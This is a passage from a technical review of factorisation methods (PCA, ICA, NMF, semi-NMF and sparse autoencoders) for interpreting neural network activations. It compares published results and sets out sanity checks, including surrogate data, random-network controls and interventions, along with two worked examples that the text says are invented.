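Much of NMF's reputation for interpretability comes from work on image classifiers. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations* (Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced ICE and considered both NMF and PCA for extracting components. Fel and colleagues cite the human studies of ICE and CRAFT as evidence that people understand NMF components. Their own experiments measured other properties and showed interpretability only by example. For images of rabbits in ResNet50, they display the image crops with the highest coefficients on each method's three most important components, and describe NMF's as particularly interpretable. This is a weak test of the claim because it covers only three components per method, all from one class.

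NMF's constraint gives a reason to expect its components to look interpretable. Suppose a component is (0.71, 0.71), so it involves two neurons equally. PCA projects activation vectors onto the component, which gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same coefficient of 0.71 even though they have no active neuron in common. Someone who reads the top examples may therefore find two unrelated themes. In an exact NMF, a coefficient of 0.71 requires both neurons to have activations of at least 0.5, because no other component can subtract anything. Both neurons must therefore be active in all the top examples.

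Under NMF, two activation vectors with large coefficients on the same component must be similar. If the vectors and the component all have length one, and both coefficients are at least c, then every entry of both vectors is at least c times the component's corresponding entry. Their cosine similarity is therefore at least c². This bound is 0.64 for c = 0.8 but only 0.25 for c = 0.5, so it is useful only when the component makes up much of each activation. Semi-NMF has no such guarantee, because another component with negative entries can cancel part of the first.

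ICA can also produce top examples with a common theme, but for a different reason. If a feature is present in 1% of tokens, its ICA coefficient on those tokens is about 10 standard deviations above the mean. In a sample of a million tokens, the 20 highest values of a Gaussian coefficient are only about 4 to 5 standard deviations above the mean, and each may come from a different combination of weak influences. The top examples of a heavy-tailed coefficient are therefore more likely to have the same cause. PCA maximizes only variance, so it does not select for heavy tails.

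Interpretability research has since shifted from image classifiers towards language models, whose activations usually include both positive and negative values. The case for using NMF on image classifiers therefore doesn't apply directly to language models.

### Signed components need two labels

The two ends of a PCA or ICA component can mean different things, so a fair test has to describe both, or at least treat them consistently.

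Parekh and colleagues compared factorisation methods on DePALM, a model in which an unmodified language model, OPT-6.7B, writes captions from the output of an image encoder. For a word such as "dog", they collected one residual-stream vector per image, from layer 31 of 32, at the position where the model predicted that word. They factorised these vectors and described each component by the five images with the largest coefficients and by the words that its direction most promotes in the model's output.

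The semi-NMF components for "dog" included ones for hot dogs, black and brown fur, long hair, puppies and running. To test such descriptions, the researchers took the strongest component for each new image and measured how well its words fitted the image using CLIPScore, which compares a separate model's representations of the image and the text. On the four words in their main results, semi-NMF scored between 0.61 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 to 0.54 for random words and 0.73 to 0.80 for human-written captions. K-means also did well, while PCA did clearly worse than both.

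Part of PCA's poor result may come from the scoring. The researchers chose images and components by the absolute value of the coefficient but took the words only from the positive direction, so an image with a large negative coefficient gets the words for the opposite end of the component. Semi-NMF and k-means cannot have this problem because their coefficients are never negative.

Centring probably also works against PCA. Every vector in the "dog" data comes from a point where the model predicted the word "dog", so subtracting the mean removes much of what the vectors have in common. Semi-NMF and k-means keep the mean, and a component whose words include "dog" will fit any picture of a dog. One of the study's baselines supports this explanation. It uses the longest activation vectors as components, without any factorisation, yet it almost equalled semi-NMF on "train" (0.642 against 0.646)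 and beat it on "bus" (0.667 against 0.634).

Parekh and colleagues also measured how many words the components shared. Averaged over the four words, the overlap was 0.5% for PCA, 13% for semi-NMF and 46% for k-means. They concluded that semi-NMF offered the best balance between fitting the images and keeping the components distinct. PCA's low overlap isn't strong evidence that it separates concepts, though, because random perpendicular directions would probably promote different words too.

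The researchers say nobody had previously used semi-NMF to extract concepts in this way. Shafran and colleagues have since applied semi-NMF to text-only models.

### Predicting a classifier from its components

Poché and colleagues tested whether components help a reader predict how a classifier behaves. The classifiers sorted biographies by occupation, film reviews by sentiment and tweets by emotion. The reader was another language model, usually GPT-4o-mini. It received the most important components for each class and, in most versions, 20 texts with the classifier's predictions. It then predicted the classifier's output on 20 new texts. The classifier was wrong on half of the 40 texts, so labelling the texts correctly wasn't enough to predict its output.

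The researchers described each component by the five words that activated it most. If the component also took negative values, they added a second list of the five words with the lowest coefficients. They tried several values of k and chose the best for each method and data set. The table shows the resulting ranks, where 1 is best and ties are possible. It leaves out SVD, which came last overall.

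| Classifier | PCA | ICA | NMF | SAE | Individual neurons | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 5 | 1 | – | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| T5 | 5 | 2 | – | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5 | 1 | – | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| DistilBERT with added ReLU | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| T5 with added ReLU | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| All settings | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

NMF came first overall, but the researchers could use it only on versions of DistilBERT and T5 to which they had added a ReLU before further training. In these versions, individual neurons ranked first and second. The ReLU may have made the neurons easier to interpret, which would particularly help NMF because its constraint depends on the neuron coordinates. The result is good evidence for NMF in networks with a ReLU at the relevant site, but we can't tell from it whether adding a ReLU to another network would be worthwhile, or how NMF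 would do on signed activations.

On the unmodified models, ICA and SAEs shared the top two places. For DistilBERT and T5, PCA ranked below giving the reader no explanation. However, this finding is not robust. In a smaller experiment with three different readers, which used only the modified models and two data sets, PCA ranked just above no explanation with every reader. The paper's text puts PCA below no explanation in this experiment, but its table shows it above.

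The overall ranks also don't show how little the explanations sometimes helped. When GPT-4o-mini saw real class names such as "surgeon", the explanations made no detectable difference, and the researchers suspect that the model ignored them. The explanations clearly helped only when placeholders such as "Class_0" replaced the real names. Some of the comparisons behind the ranking may therefore be mostly noise.

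Poché and colleagues suggest that NMF and SAEs did well because their coefficients are positive and sparse, while PCA compresses information into as few dimensions as possible. ICA's results support the sparsity part of this explanation more than the positivity part, since ICA's coefficients can be positive or negative.

Two word lists per component may have helped ICA. The researchers also tried giving each component a single label, the one whose example sentences activated it most. With this method, ICA fell from second place to fourth, while NMF stayed first. We would expect this fall if a single label leaves out one end of a component. But individual neurons rose from fourth place to joint first, even though neurons in the unmodified models also take positive and negative values, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sign.

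### Automated explanations favour narrow triggers

In the usual automated test of interpretability for language models, a language model describes a component from its top examples, then uses the description to predict the component's coefficients on other texts. The interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual coefficients. Bills and colleagues published the original method in 2023. That year, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues used automated scores to compare SAEs with PCA and ICA, and SAEs scored higher than both.

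Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2025, using short factual statements such as "the capital of Flanders is Brussels". For each component, they measured coefficients on 20 facts and showed GPT-4o-mini the three with the highest values. GPT-4o-mini then predicted the coefficients for six more facts, three with high values and three chosen at random. In Gemma-2 9B, SAE features scored about 0.64, roughly twice the score of ICA, the strongest baseline.

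They also report the gap between SAEs and each alternative in standard deviations. In the 2B and 9B models, the gap was 0.71 and 0.85 for ICA, 1.29 and 1.27 for PCA, and 1.64 and 2.09 for random directions. ICA was therefore closer to the SAEs than PCA was, and PCA did only moderately better than random directions.

This kind of test suits components with narrow triggers, such as a single word, because every top example contains the trigger. If a component responds to legal language in general, the top examples may also share a formal style, long sentences and references to dates, and the language model has to guess which of these matters. Liu and Han's finding that ICA components with high kurtosis tend to need less context is consistent with this.

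Random comparison texts also let overly broad descriptions pass. Suppose a component responds only to capital cities but GPT-4o-mini describes it as "geography". The description will still separate three facts about capitals from three random facts, unless one of the random facts is also about geography. A harder test would use facts about rivers or borders for comparison.

These weaknesses affect the ranking of methods as well as their scores. A large SAE dictionary can have separate components for many narrow cases, while PCA and ICA can return at most one component per dimension. A method may therefore score higher on average because it divides its features more finely, not because its components match the network's features better.

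### Reconstruction, stability and influence on the output

Methods whose components look interpretable don't necessarily reconstruct the activations well. In the comparison by Fel and colleagues, PCA had the lowest reconstruction error, as it must, NMF was in between, and k-means had the highest, with relative errors between 0.66 and 0.84 depending on the network. But k-means was the most stable when the researchers repeated the factorisation on different subsets of images, with an instability score of 0.04 to 0.08, compared with 0.14 to 0.17 for NMF and 0.38 to 0.43 for PCA.

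K-means gives each image a single component, so its coefficients are as sparse as possible but it can't represent combinations. Fel and colleagues recommend NMF as a compromise, which is reasonable for users who care as much about stability as about error. Their measures of realistic reconstruction don't all favour NMF. Its reconstructions were closer to real activation vectors than PCA's in all three networks, though only by 0.01 in MobileNetV2. When Fel and colleagues compared the whole distribution of reconstructions with that of the data, NMF was better in one network, worse in another and equal in the third.

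In their second test, Chen and colleagues separately measured the components' influence on the model's output by removing the most active ones and recording how much the probability of the correct answer fell. In Gemma-2 9B, removing SAE features lowered it by about 78%. This was about 1.3 times the effect of removing ICA components, a much smaller gap than the factor of two in the interpretability scores.

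Two details of the procedure make even this gap uncertain:

- The researchers selected components whose coefficients exceeded 30% of the largest coefficient. This excludes all negative coefficients, however large, although the sign of an ICA or PCA component is arbitrary.
- They compared the model's original output with its output after they replaced the activations by a reconstruction without the selected features. An SAE's ordinary reconstruction error therefore counts as part of the effect of removing features. The effect of reconstruction alone would have been a better starting point.

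Instead of relying on top examples to interpret components, Katuwal and colleagues compared each component's coefficients between participants with and without particular health conditions. They did the same for sex, age and body mass index, and used blood type as a control because pulse and motion sensors shouldn't be able to detect it. They describe ICA's components as the most interpretable because each tends to be associated with only a few conditions. However, they show these associations only for ICA and the raw coordinates, so readers can't check the claim against PCA or NMF.

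They also tested whether classifiers transfer between networks. For example, they trained a classifier for heart conditions on one network's coefficients and applied it to the matching coefficients from another network. The table shows averages over eight groups of health conditions. The scores are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a random participant with the condition above a random participant without it, so 0.5 is chance. Classifiers tested on the network they were trained on averaged 0.78.

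| Coefficients | Components matched one to one | Free linear map between networks | Linear map with a very small sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates | 0.67 | – | – |
| PCA | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| ICA | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| NMF | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

When individual components had to correspond, ICA scored highest, but only slightly higher than the raw coordinates. With a free linear map, PCA and ICA scored the same, as expected when both use all 256 dimensions. NMF scored lower, which suggests that it lost information. The researchers attribute this to non-negativity being a poor match for these vectors.

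PCA's high score in the last column may be misleading. The penalty was so small that the last two columns should be nearly equal, as they are for ICA. The difference for PCA may come more from how the program fits the penalised map than from the components themselves.

NMF's low score in the first column is also surprising, because its matched components agreed better across networks than ICA's did in the researchers' correlation test. Scale may be the reason. The matching, as the researchers describe it, corrects the signs of the coefficients but not their size. ICA gives every coefficient the same variance and NMF does not, so the weights of a classifier trained on one network's NMF coefficients may not suit the other's. Whatever the reason, highly correlated components are not always interchangeable in a classifier.

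We have no ranking of the four methods for steering, because Shafran and colleagues didn't test PCA, ICA or NMF. Ablation results are a poor substitute, because removing a component shows that a particular answer depended on it, while steering requires that adding the component produces the intended change in other texts.

### Why the verdicts on ICA differ

Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2023) found ICA weaker than SAEs, while Liu and Han (2026) found it competitive with public SAEs in probing tests. The two studies fitted ICA differently and measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other.

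Liu and Han attribute part of the difference to the 2023 study's FastICA program. If it failed to converge, some of the directions it returned may have been close to arbitrary. The 2025 results from Chen and colleagues may be unreliable too. They report four times as many ICA components as neurons, but standard FastICA cannot return more components than dimensions, so it isn't clear what the program fitted. They also used the cubic version of FastICA, which is the most sensitive to a few extreme tokens.

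The tests also favour different components. Automated explanation favours components with narrow triggers that are visible in a few examples. Liu and Han's probing test averages over whole texts, which favours components that stay active across many tokens. The same components could therefore do well in probing and badly in automated explanation.

Liu and Han also let the classifier use both positive and negative values of every ICA coefficient, whereas Chen and colleagues selected only components with large positive coefficients.

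The quality of the SAEs also affects at least some of the results. ICA tied with SAEs in Poché and colleagues' overall ranking, but they trained their own SAEs with an older recipe and warn that this probably underestimates SAEs. Weak SAEs are a less likely explanation for Liu and Han's results, because Liu and Han used public SAEs, including some from the Gemma Scope collection, which Chen and colleagues also used.

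We can't tell how much each of these differences contributes. Liu and Han compared ICA with SAEs by probing and by damaging classifiers, not by automated explanation, so their study doesn't show whether a converged ICA would have changed the 2023 result. To test this directly, someone would have to rerun the 2023 test with a converged ICA and separate descriptions for the two ends of each component.

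The evidence comparing ICA with PCA is more consistent. ICA did better in both tests by Chen and colleagues, in the overall ranking by Poché and colleagues, and in Liu and Han's probing. The exceptions concern other goals, such as transferring a classifier between networks. ICA is therefore the stronger baseline for finding components that a reader can label, and the 2023 result is no longer a good reason to leave it out of a comparison.

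## Testing whether a component reflects the network or the method

A component with a convincing label may come from the method, the text or the network's architecture rather than from what the network learned. The checks below are in rough order of effort, easiest first, so a component that fails an early check needs no further testing.

### Refit and match the components

The first test is to fit the method again and see whether the same components come back. Refitting from new starting values tests whether the algorithm keeps reaching the same solution, and refitting on new data tests whether that solution depends on the sample. The new data should come from different documents, because tokens from one document resemble each other. Only new data can test PCA, which has no starting values, or NMF with a fixed start.

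The order of the components changes between runs, so they need matching. Fel and colleagues did this with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the best total score. The score here is the cosine similarity of two components, or its absolute value for PCA and ICA, whose signs are arbitrary. Suppose two runs have these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
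| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Taking the best pair first matches A1 with B1 and leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.00. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65. The pairing has to be one to one because otherwise several near-copies in one run could all match a single component in the other. For ICA, the matched coefficients are also worth correlating on held-out tokens, since components with similar writing directions can have different reading directions.

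The cosine similarity expected by chance depends on the method. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, but non-negative vectors have a positive cosine unless they share no active neurons. If their entries are the absolute values of independent standard normal numbers, their cosine is about 0.64. This may explain part of NMF's better stability score in Fel and colleagues' comparison with PCA. Shuffling the entries within each component of one run, then matching the runs again, gives an estimate of the chance level.

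Poor matches have several possible causes:

- In PCA, individual components may differ while the subspace they span stays the same. Their eigenvalues are then probably close, and only the subspace is worth reporting.
- In NMF or semi-NMF, runs that end with different errors have stopped at different local optima. More starts may help.
- If the errors are equal but the components differ, the constraint allows several solutions. More starts won't help, but a further constraint might.

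SAEs are also unstable. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with different seeds share only about 30% of their features (cited in Chanin, 2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*).

A stable component can still be an artefact, because a method can produce the same error every time. PCA returns the same waves from every slowly drifting data set, and the composite "French question" component appears in every sample from that example. A program that didn't use the data and always returned the same random directions would get a perfect stability score.

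### Refit on surrogate data

The next step is to fit the method to surrogate data that lack some of the original structure. Any result that persists can't be due to the missing structure. The table shows what to expect from two surrogates that take only a few lines of code.

| Surrogate | What it keeps | PCA | ICA | NMF and semi-NMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance | Means and covariances | Same components, apart from sampling error | Excess kurtosis falls close to zero | NMF cannot fit the negative values; plain semi-NMF fits about as well as before |
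| Each column shuffled separately | Each neuron's own distribution | Roughly the individual neurons, if their variances differ clearly | Individual neurons, possibly with high kurtosis | Error rises if the real neurons shared components |

**Gaussian surrogate data** is most useful for testing ICA. A fair comparison refits ICA to the surrogate, because an optimiser can find some kurtosis even in noise. For example, it can choose the direction of a single token. In whitened Gaussian data with d dimensions and n tokens, that direction has an excess kurtosis of roughly d²/n. With 768 dimensions, this is about 590 for 1,000 tokens and 0.6 for a million.

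Liu and Han compared their ICA components with random directions, which involve no optimisation. For GPT-2 Small, they used a million tokens, and the components they describe have an excess kurtosis of 23 or more, so the calculation suggests that refitting to a surrogate would have changed little.

Comparing the sparsity of the coefficients for X and the surrogate is a better test of whether semi-NMF has found structure beyond the covariance than comparing reconstruction error. Reconstruction error can't show this because Gillis and Kumar's bounds on it depend only on the singular values of X, which are nearly the same for the surrogate.

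Shuffling each neuron's column separately removes all relations between neurons. In the two-neuron example, ICA on the shuffled data returns the individual neurons, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and no longer finds the question direction (1, 1). High kurtosis may remain because single neurons can have heavy tails, so the Gaussian surrogate is still needed. An NMF component that describes the mean also remains, because shuffling doesn't change the column means.

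### Refit on a network that has learned nothing

A randomly initialised network keeps the text and the architecture but has no training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several controls:

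- the model at initialisation, before any training
- the model with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance
- the same replacement, but with the trained token embeddings kept
- the trained model with fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word had no consistent representation

For each SAE, a language model described 100 features and then tried to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones. In many settings, SAEs on randomised networks scored about as well as those on trained networks, especially in the larger models. Only the control with inconsistent embeddings scored near chance.

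A feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model shows how this can happen. It responded to the word "trainers", whether the text was about sports shoes or tennis coaches. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve sparse structure in the input. If an activation vector is x = cD, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

xW = c(DW).

The components change, but the coefficients, top examples and labels stay the same. Real layers are nonlinear, and in small simulations a random MLP also seemed to make its input sparser. Heap and colleagues did not determine which effect mattered more.

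They did find a measure that separated trained networks from randomised ones. For each feature, they summed the activation on each distinct token in its top examples and computed the entropy of the resulting distribution. The entropy is zero if the feature responds to only one token. It rose with depth in trained networks, but in randomised networks it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. Only trained networks had features that responded to many different tokens and were still easy to explain.

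Although this study tested only SAEs, the linear argument applies to all four methods. It applies especially to ICA, which recovers the same coefficients after any invertible linear map. Without a random-network control, the 85% of components that Liu and Han's annotators labelled with confidence is therefore weak evidence of learning. A component that also appears in a random network may still be real, since a trained network can represent the word "trainers" too, but its label isn't evidence that training produced it.

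### Randomise part of the method

We can also keep the real activations and randomise part of the method. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs whose encoder or decoder stayed at its random starting values. In a third version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. These baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72).

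The third version's good scores may reflect some real learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that start, which is a large overlap in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Even so, the scores can't show that a fully trained SAE has found the right directions.

For ICA, the equivalent control is a random rotation of the whitened principal components. It has the same reconstruction error as ICA and its coefficients are also uncorrelated, so any difference in labels must come from the search for non-Gaussian directions. For semi-NMF with sparse components, the control is random groups with the same number of neurons. Annotators should see components and controls mixed together, without knowing which is which.

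A direct way to test a method is to run it on artificial data built from known features. Korznikov and colleagues built such data from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some active much more often than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them frequent ones. The fourth, which allows a fixed number of active features per input, recovered 43%. Users of any factorisation can run a similar test with artificial features as frequent and as correlated as the ones they hope to find.

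### Vary the number of components

A component that appears at only one value of k, the number of components, is hard to attribute to the network. ICA, NMF and semi-NMF therefore need refitting at several values, such as 100, 200 and 400. PCA doesn't, because its first 100 components stay the same when k increases.

When we refit ICA with more components, the squared correlations between old and new coefficients show what happened to each old component. If ICA starts with PCA on the same data, each old coefficient is a linear combination of the new ones, and its squared correlations with them add up to 1. A value of 0.97 for one new component means the old component is nearly unchanged. Values of 0.5 and 0.48 mean it has split in two, and many small values mean it has spread across many new ones. In NMF and semi-NMF, the squared correlations don't have to add up to 1, but we can try to rebuild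 each old component as a non-negative combination of new ones.

If a "legal text" component splits into contracts and court reports when k increases, and both labels still fit on new prompts, the larger k has added detail. If both halves respond to the same texts, the split probably comes from the method having a spare component. If several unrelated topics share one component, k may be too small.

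Semi-NMF can also return components that cancel each other. To detect this, divide the total squared length of the separate contributions by the squared length of the reconstruction:

Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ²‖dⱼ‖² / ‖CD‖².

For PCA and ICA, this ratio is exactly 1 on the data used for fitting, because the coefficients are uncorrelated. For NMF it is at most 1, because non-negative contributions can't cancel, and for semi-NMF it has no upper limit. In the earlier semi-NMF reconstruction of (−3, 2), the contributions were (0, 5) and (−3, −3), so the ratio is (25 + 18)/13, or 3.3. If the ratio rises steeply with k, the added components may be mostly cancelling each other.

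### Test the labels on new prompts

A component's label should predict its coefficients on text that wasn't used to choose the label. As in Liu and Han's audit, the test needs to compare prompts that fit the label with similar prompts that don't, rather than with unrelated text.

Liu and Han also used matched prompts to check the published label of an SAE feature in Gemma, "positive affirmations and encouragement". The feature's activation was 99.5 for a sentence about a woman who loved books, travel and beauty. It fell to 77.0 when they made the subject male, and to 40.75 for a man who loved cars, football and video games. All three sentences are about equally positive, so the label leaves out much of what affects the feature's activation.

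PCA and ICA components need separate prompts for their positive and negative ends. NMF and semi-NMF coefficients are never negative, so the test is whether they are close to zero when the concept is absent. For all four methods, it helps to read examples with moderate coefficients, because a label may describe only the most extreme cases.

Testing more components also lets more meaningless labels pass by chance. If a component must score higher on the prompt that fits its label in all of ten matched pairs, a meaningless label passes with probability 1/1,024. If 500 components all had meaningless labels, about 0.5 would pass on average. With only five pairs, about 16 would pass. Swapping the labels between components and repeating the test shows how many pass by chance in practice.

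### Intervene on the component

Only an intervention can show whether the network uses a component. It can also distinguish between explanations that fit the activations equally well, such as a feature for questions and a composite feature for French questions.

Subtracting component j's coefficient times its writing direction from an activation vector removes the component and leaves everything else unchanged, so the measured effect doesn't include reconstruction error. In PCA and ICA, a coefficient of zero means an average amount of the feature, so switching the feature off requires setting the coefficient to its typical value on texts without the feature.

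The researcher should choose target and non-target outcomes before intervening on a component. For a legal component, the target might be the probability of legal words after a neutral prompt, and the non-target might be the prediction error on unrelated text. Repeating the intervention with a random direction of equal length gives a baseline. The component fails the test if intervening on it doesn't affect the target or affects all the outcomes similarly.

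An intervention on a component can have the expected effect even if the component's direction is only approximately right. If the network responds roughly linearly, a direction with a cosine of 0.7 to the true feature has about 70% of the feature's effect. Repeating the intervention with the matching component from another run or method shows whether the two components' effects differ measurably.

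Benchmarks combine many interventions into one score. Chanin tested how far these scores can be trusted by running each SAEBench test five times on the same public SAE. The table shows how far apart the scores from two single runs must be before the difference is statistically reliable.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, newer version, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
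| Sparse probing, original version, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL), separation of attributes | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Targeted probe perturbation, which measures whether removing features damages one classifier more than others, is so noisy here that a method would need nearly double the average score to be reliably better. A more basic problem is that when 50 or more features were removed, every SAE that Chanin tracked scored worse as training continued. In artificial data with known features, scores from removing 10 features had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well an SAE had recovered the true directions.

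Spurious correlation removal deliberately trains a biased classifier and measures how much of the bias disappears when certain features are removed. With 10 features, it ranked a perfect set of features below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends against using either test.

Sparse probing tracked the true features much better, with correlations mostly between 0.5 and 0.9 when the SAE had enough components to represent at least some of the features. But with 16 features per classifier, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on the simplest tasks, even those that had recovered the true directions only moderately well.

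A test with low noise can also fail to show whether a component reflects the network or the method. Causal editing results varied little between runs, but Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs did as well on this test as fully trained ones.

Chanin tested only SAEs, and mostly on one language model, so we can't be sure that the results carry over to other factorisations. But the results are a good reason to give little weight to ICA's advantage over SAEs in targeted probe perturbation. ICA's advantage over PCA in sparse probing is better supported. If we report an individual component's effects on a few chosen outputs next to the effects of random directions, they are easier to interpret than any of these scores.

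### Worked example: a GELU MLP layer

The data sizes and results in this example and the next are invented. Suppose we have recorded the activations of a GELU layer's 3,072 neurons on a million tokens.

We first measure the negative share of the activations, which limits how well NMF can fit. We also clip the negative activations to zero in the running network and measure the change in loss, because even small values may matter to later layers. Suppose the negative share is 3% and the loss rises only from 3.10 to 3.11. NMF on the clipped activations is a reasonable first choice, since individual neurons are meaningful at this site and clipping creates the zeros that a unique solution depends on.

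Suppose we fit 100, 200 and 400 components, with ten random starts on each half of the documents. With 200 components, 140 match across all runs with a cosine above 0.9, compared with 2 by chance. Twenty of these also appear in the column-shuffled data, so they describe single neurons or the mean. Among the remaining 120, 90 have labels that pass on new prompts, while a randomised network yields only 30 such components. We would then intervene on the 90, using random groups of neurons of the same size as a control.

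Several results would change the choice of method:

- If the negative share were 30%, or if clipping raised the loss to 3.60, we would switch to semi-NMF with a limit on the number of neurons per component. We would then also check for cancelling components.
- If NMF runs reached the same error with different components, we would add a sparsity or minimum-volume penalty. If that didn't help, we would try ICA.
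- If the labels for individual neurons passed just as often, we would use the neurons and skip the factorisation.

### Worked example: a residual-stream layer

Suppose we have two million tokens from a residual stream with 2,304 coordinates and want components that people can label. We should first measure the length of the mean vector and the size of any massive activations. We also need to check which activations the software records. Liu and Han noticed that a popular library returns the output of GPT-2 Small's last layer after a final normalisation, so they recorded the raw output instead.

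NMF is a poor match for this site, so we start with ICA. We exclude tokens with massive activations and limit our claims to the rest. With all 2,304 dimensions, d²/n is 2.7, so noise alone could produce noticeable kurtosis. Reducing the data to 500 dimensions with PCA lowers this ratio to about 0.13 but may remove rare features, so we repeat the fit with 250 and 1,000 dimensions.

Suppose the highest excess kurtosis in the Gaussian surrogate is 0.3, and 420 of the 500 real components exceed it. We treat the other 80 only as a subspace. Of the 420, 300 match across the two halves of the data, and 240 have a label that passes on at least one side. A randomised network with the trained embeddings yields 200 such labels, nearly all for single words. The kind of component matters more than the small difference in number, so we look in the trained network for components that respond to many different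 words in a consistent context, then test them by adding their writing directions.

If only 20 components had higher kurtosis than the surrogate, we would keep those 20 and use PCA to describe the rest of the space. If ICA kept returning narrow composites such as contract law, and we needed a general component for legal language, we would try Parekh and colleagues' version of semi-NMF, which penalises the sum of the coefficients. The new component would have to pass the same checks, since sparse methods can also give misleading components when features are nested. If we needed more than 2,304 components, an SAE would be the natural alternative.
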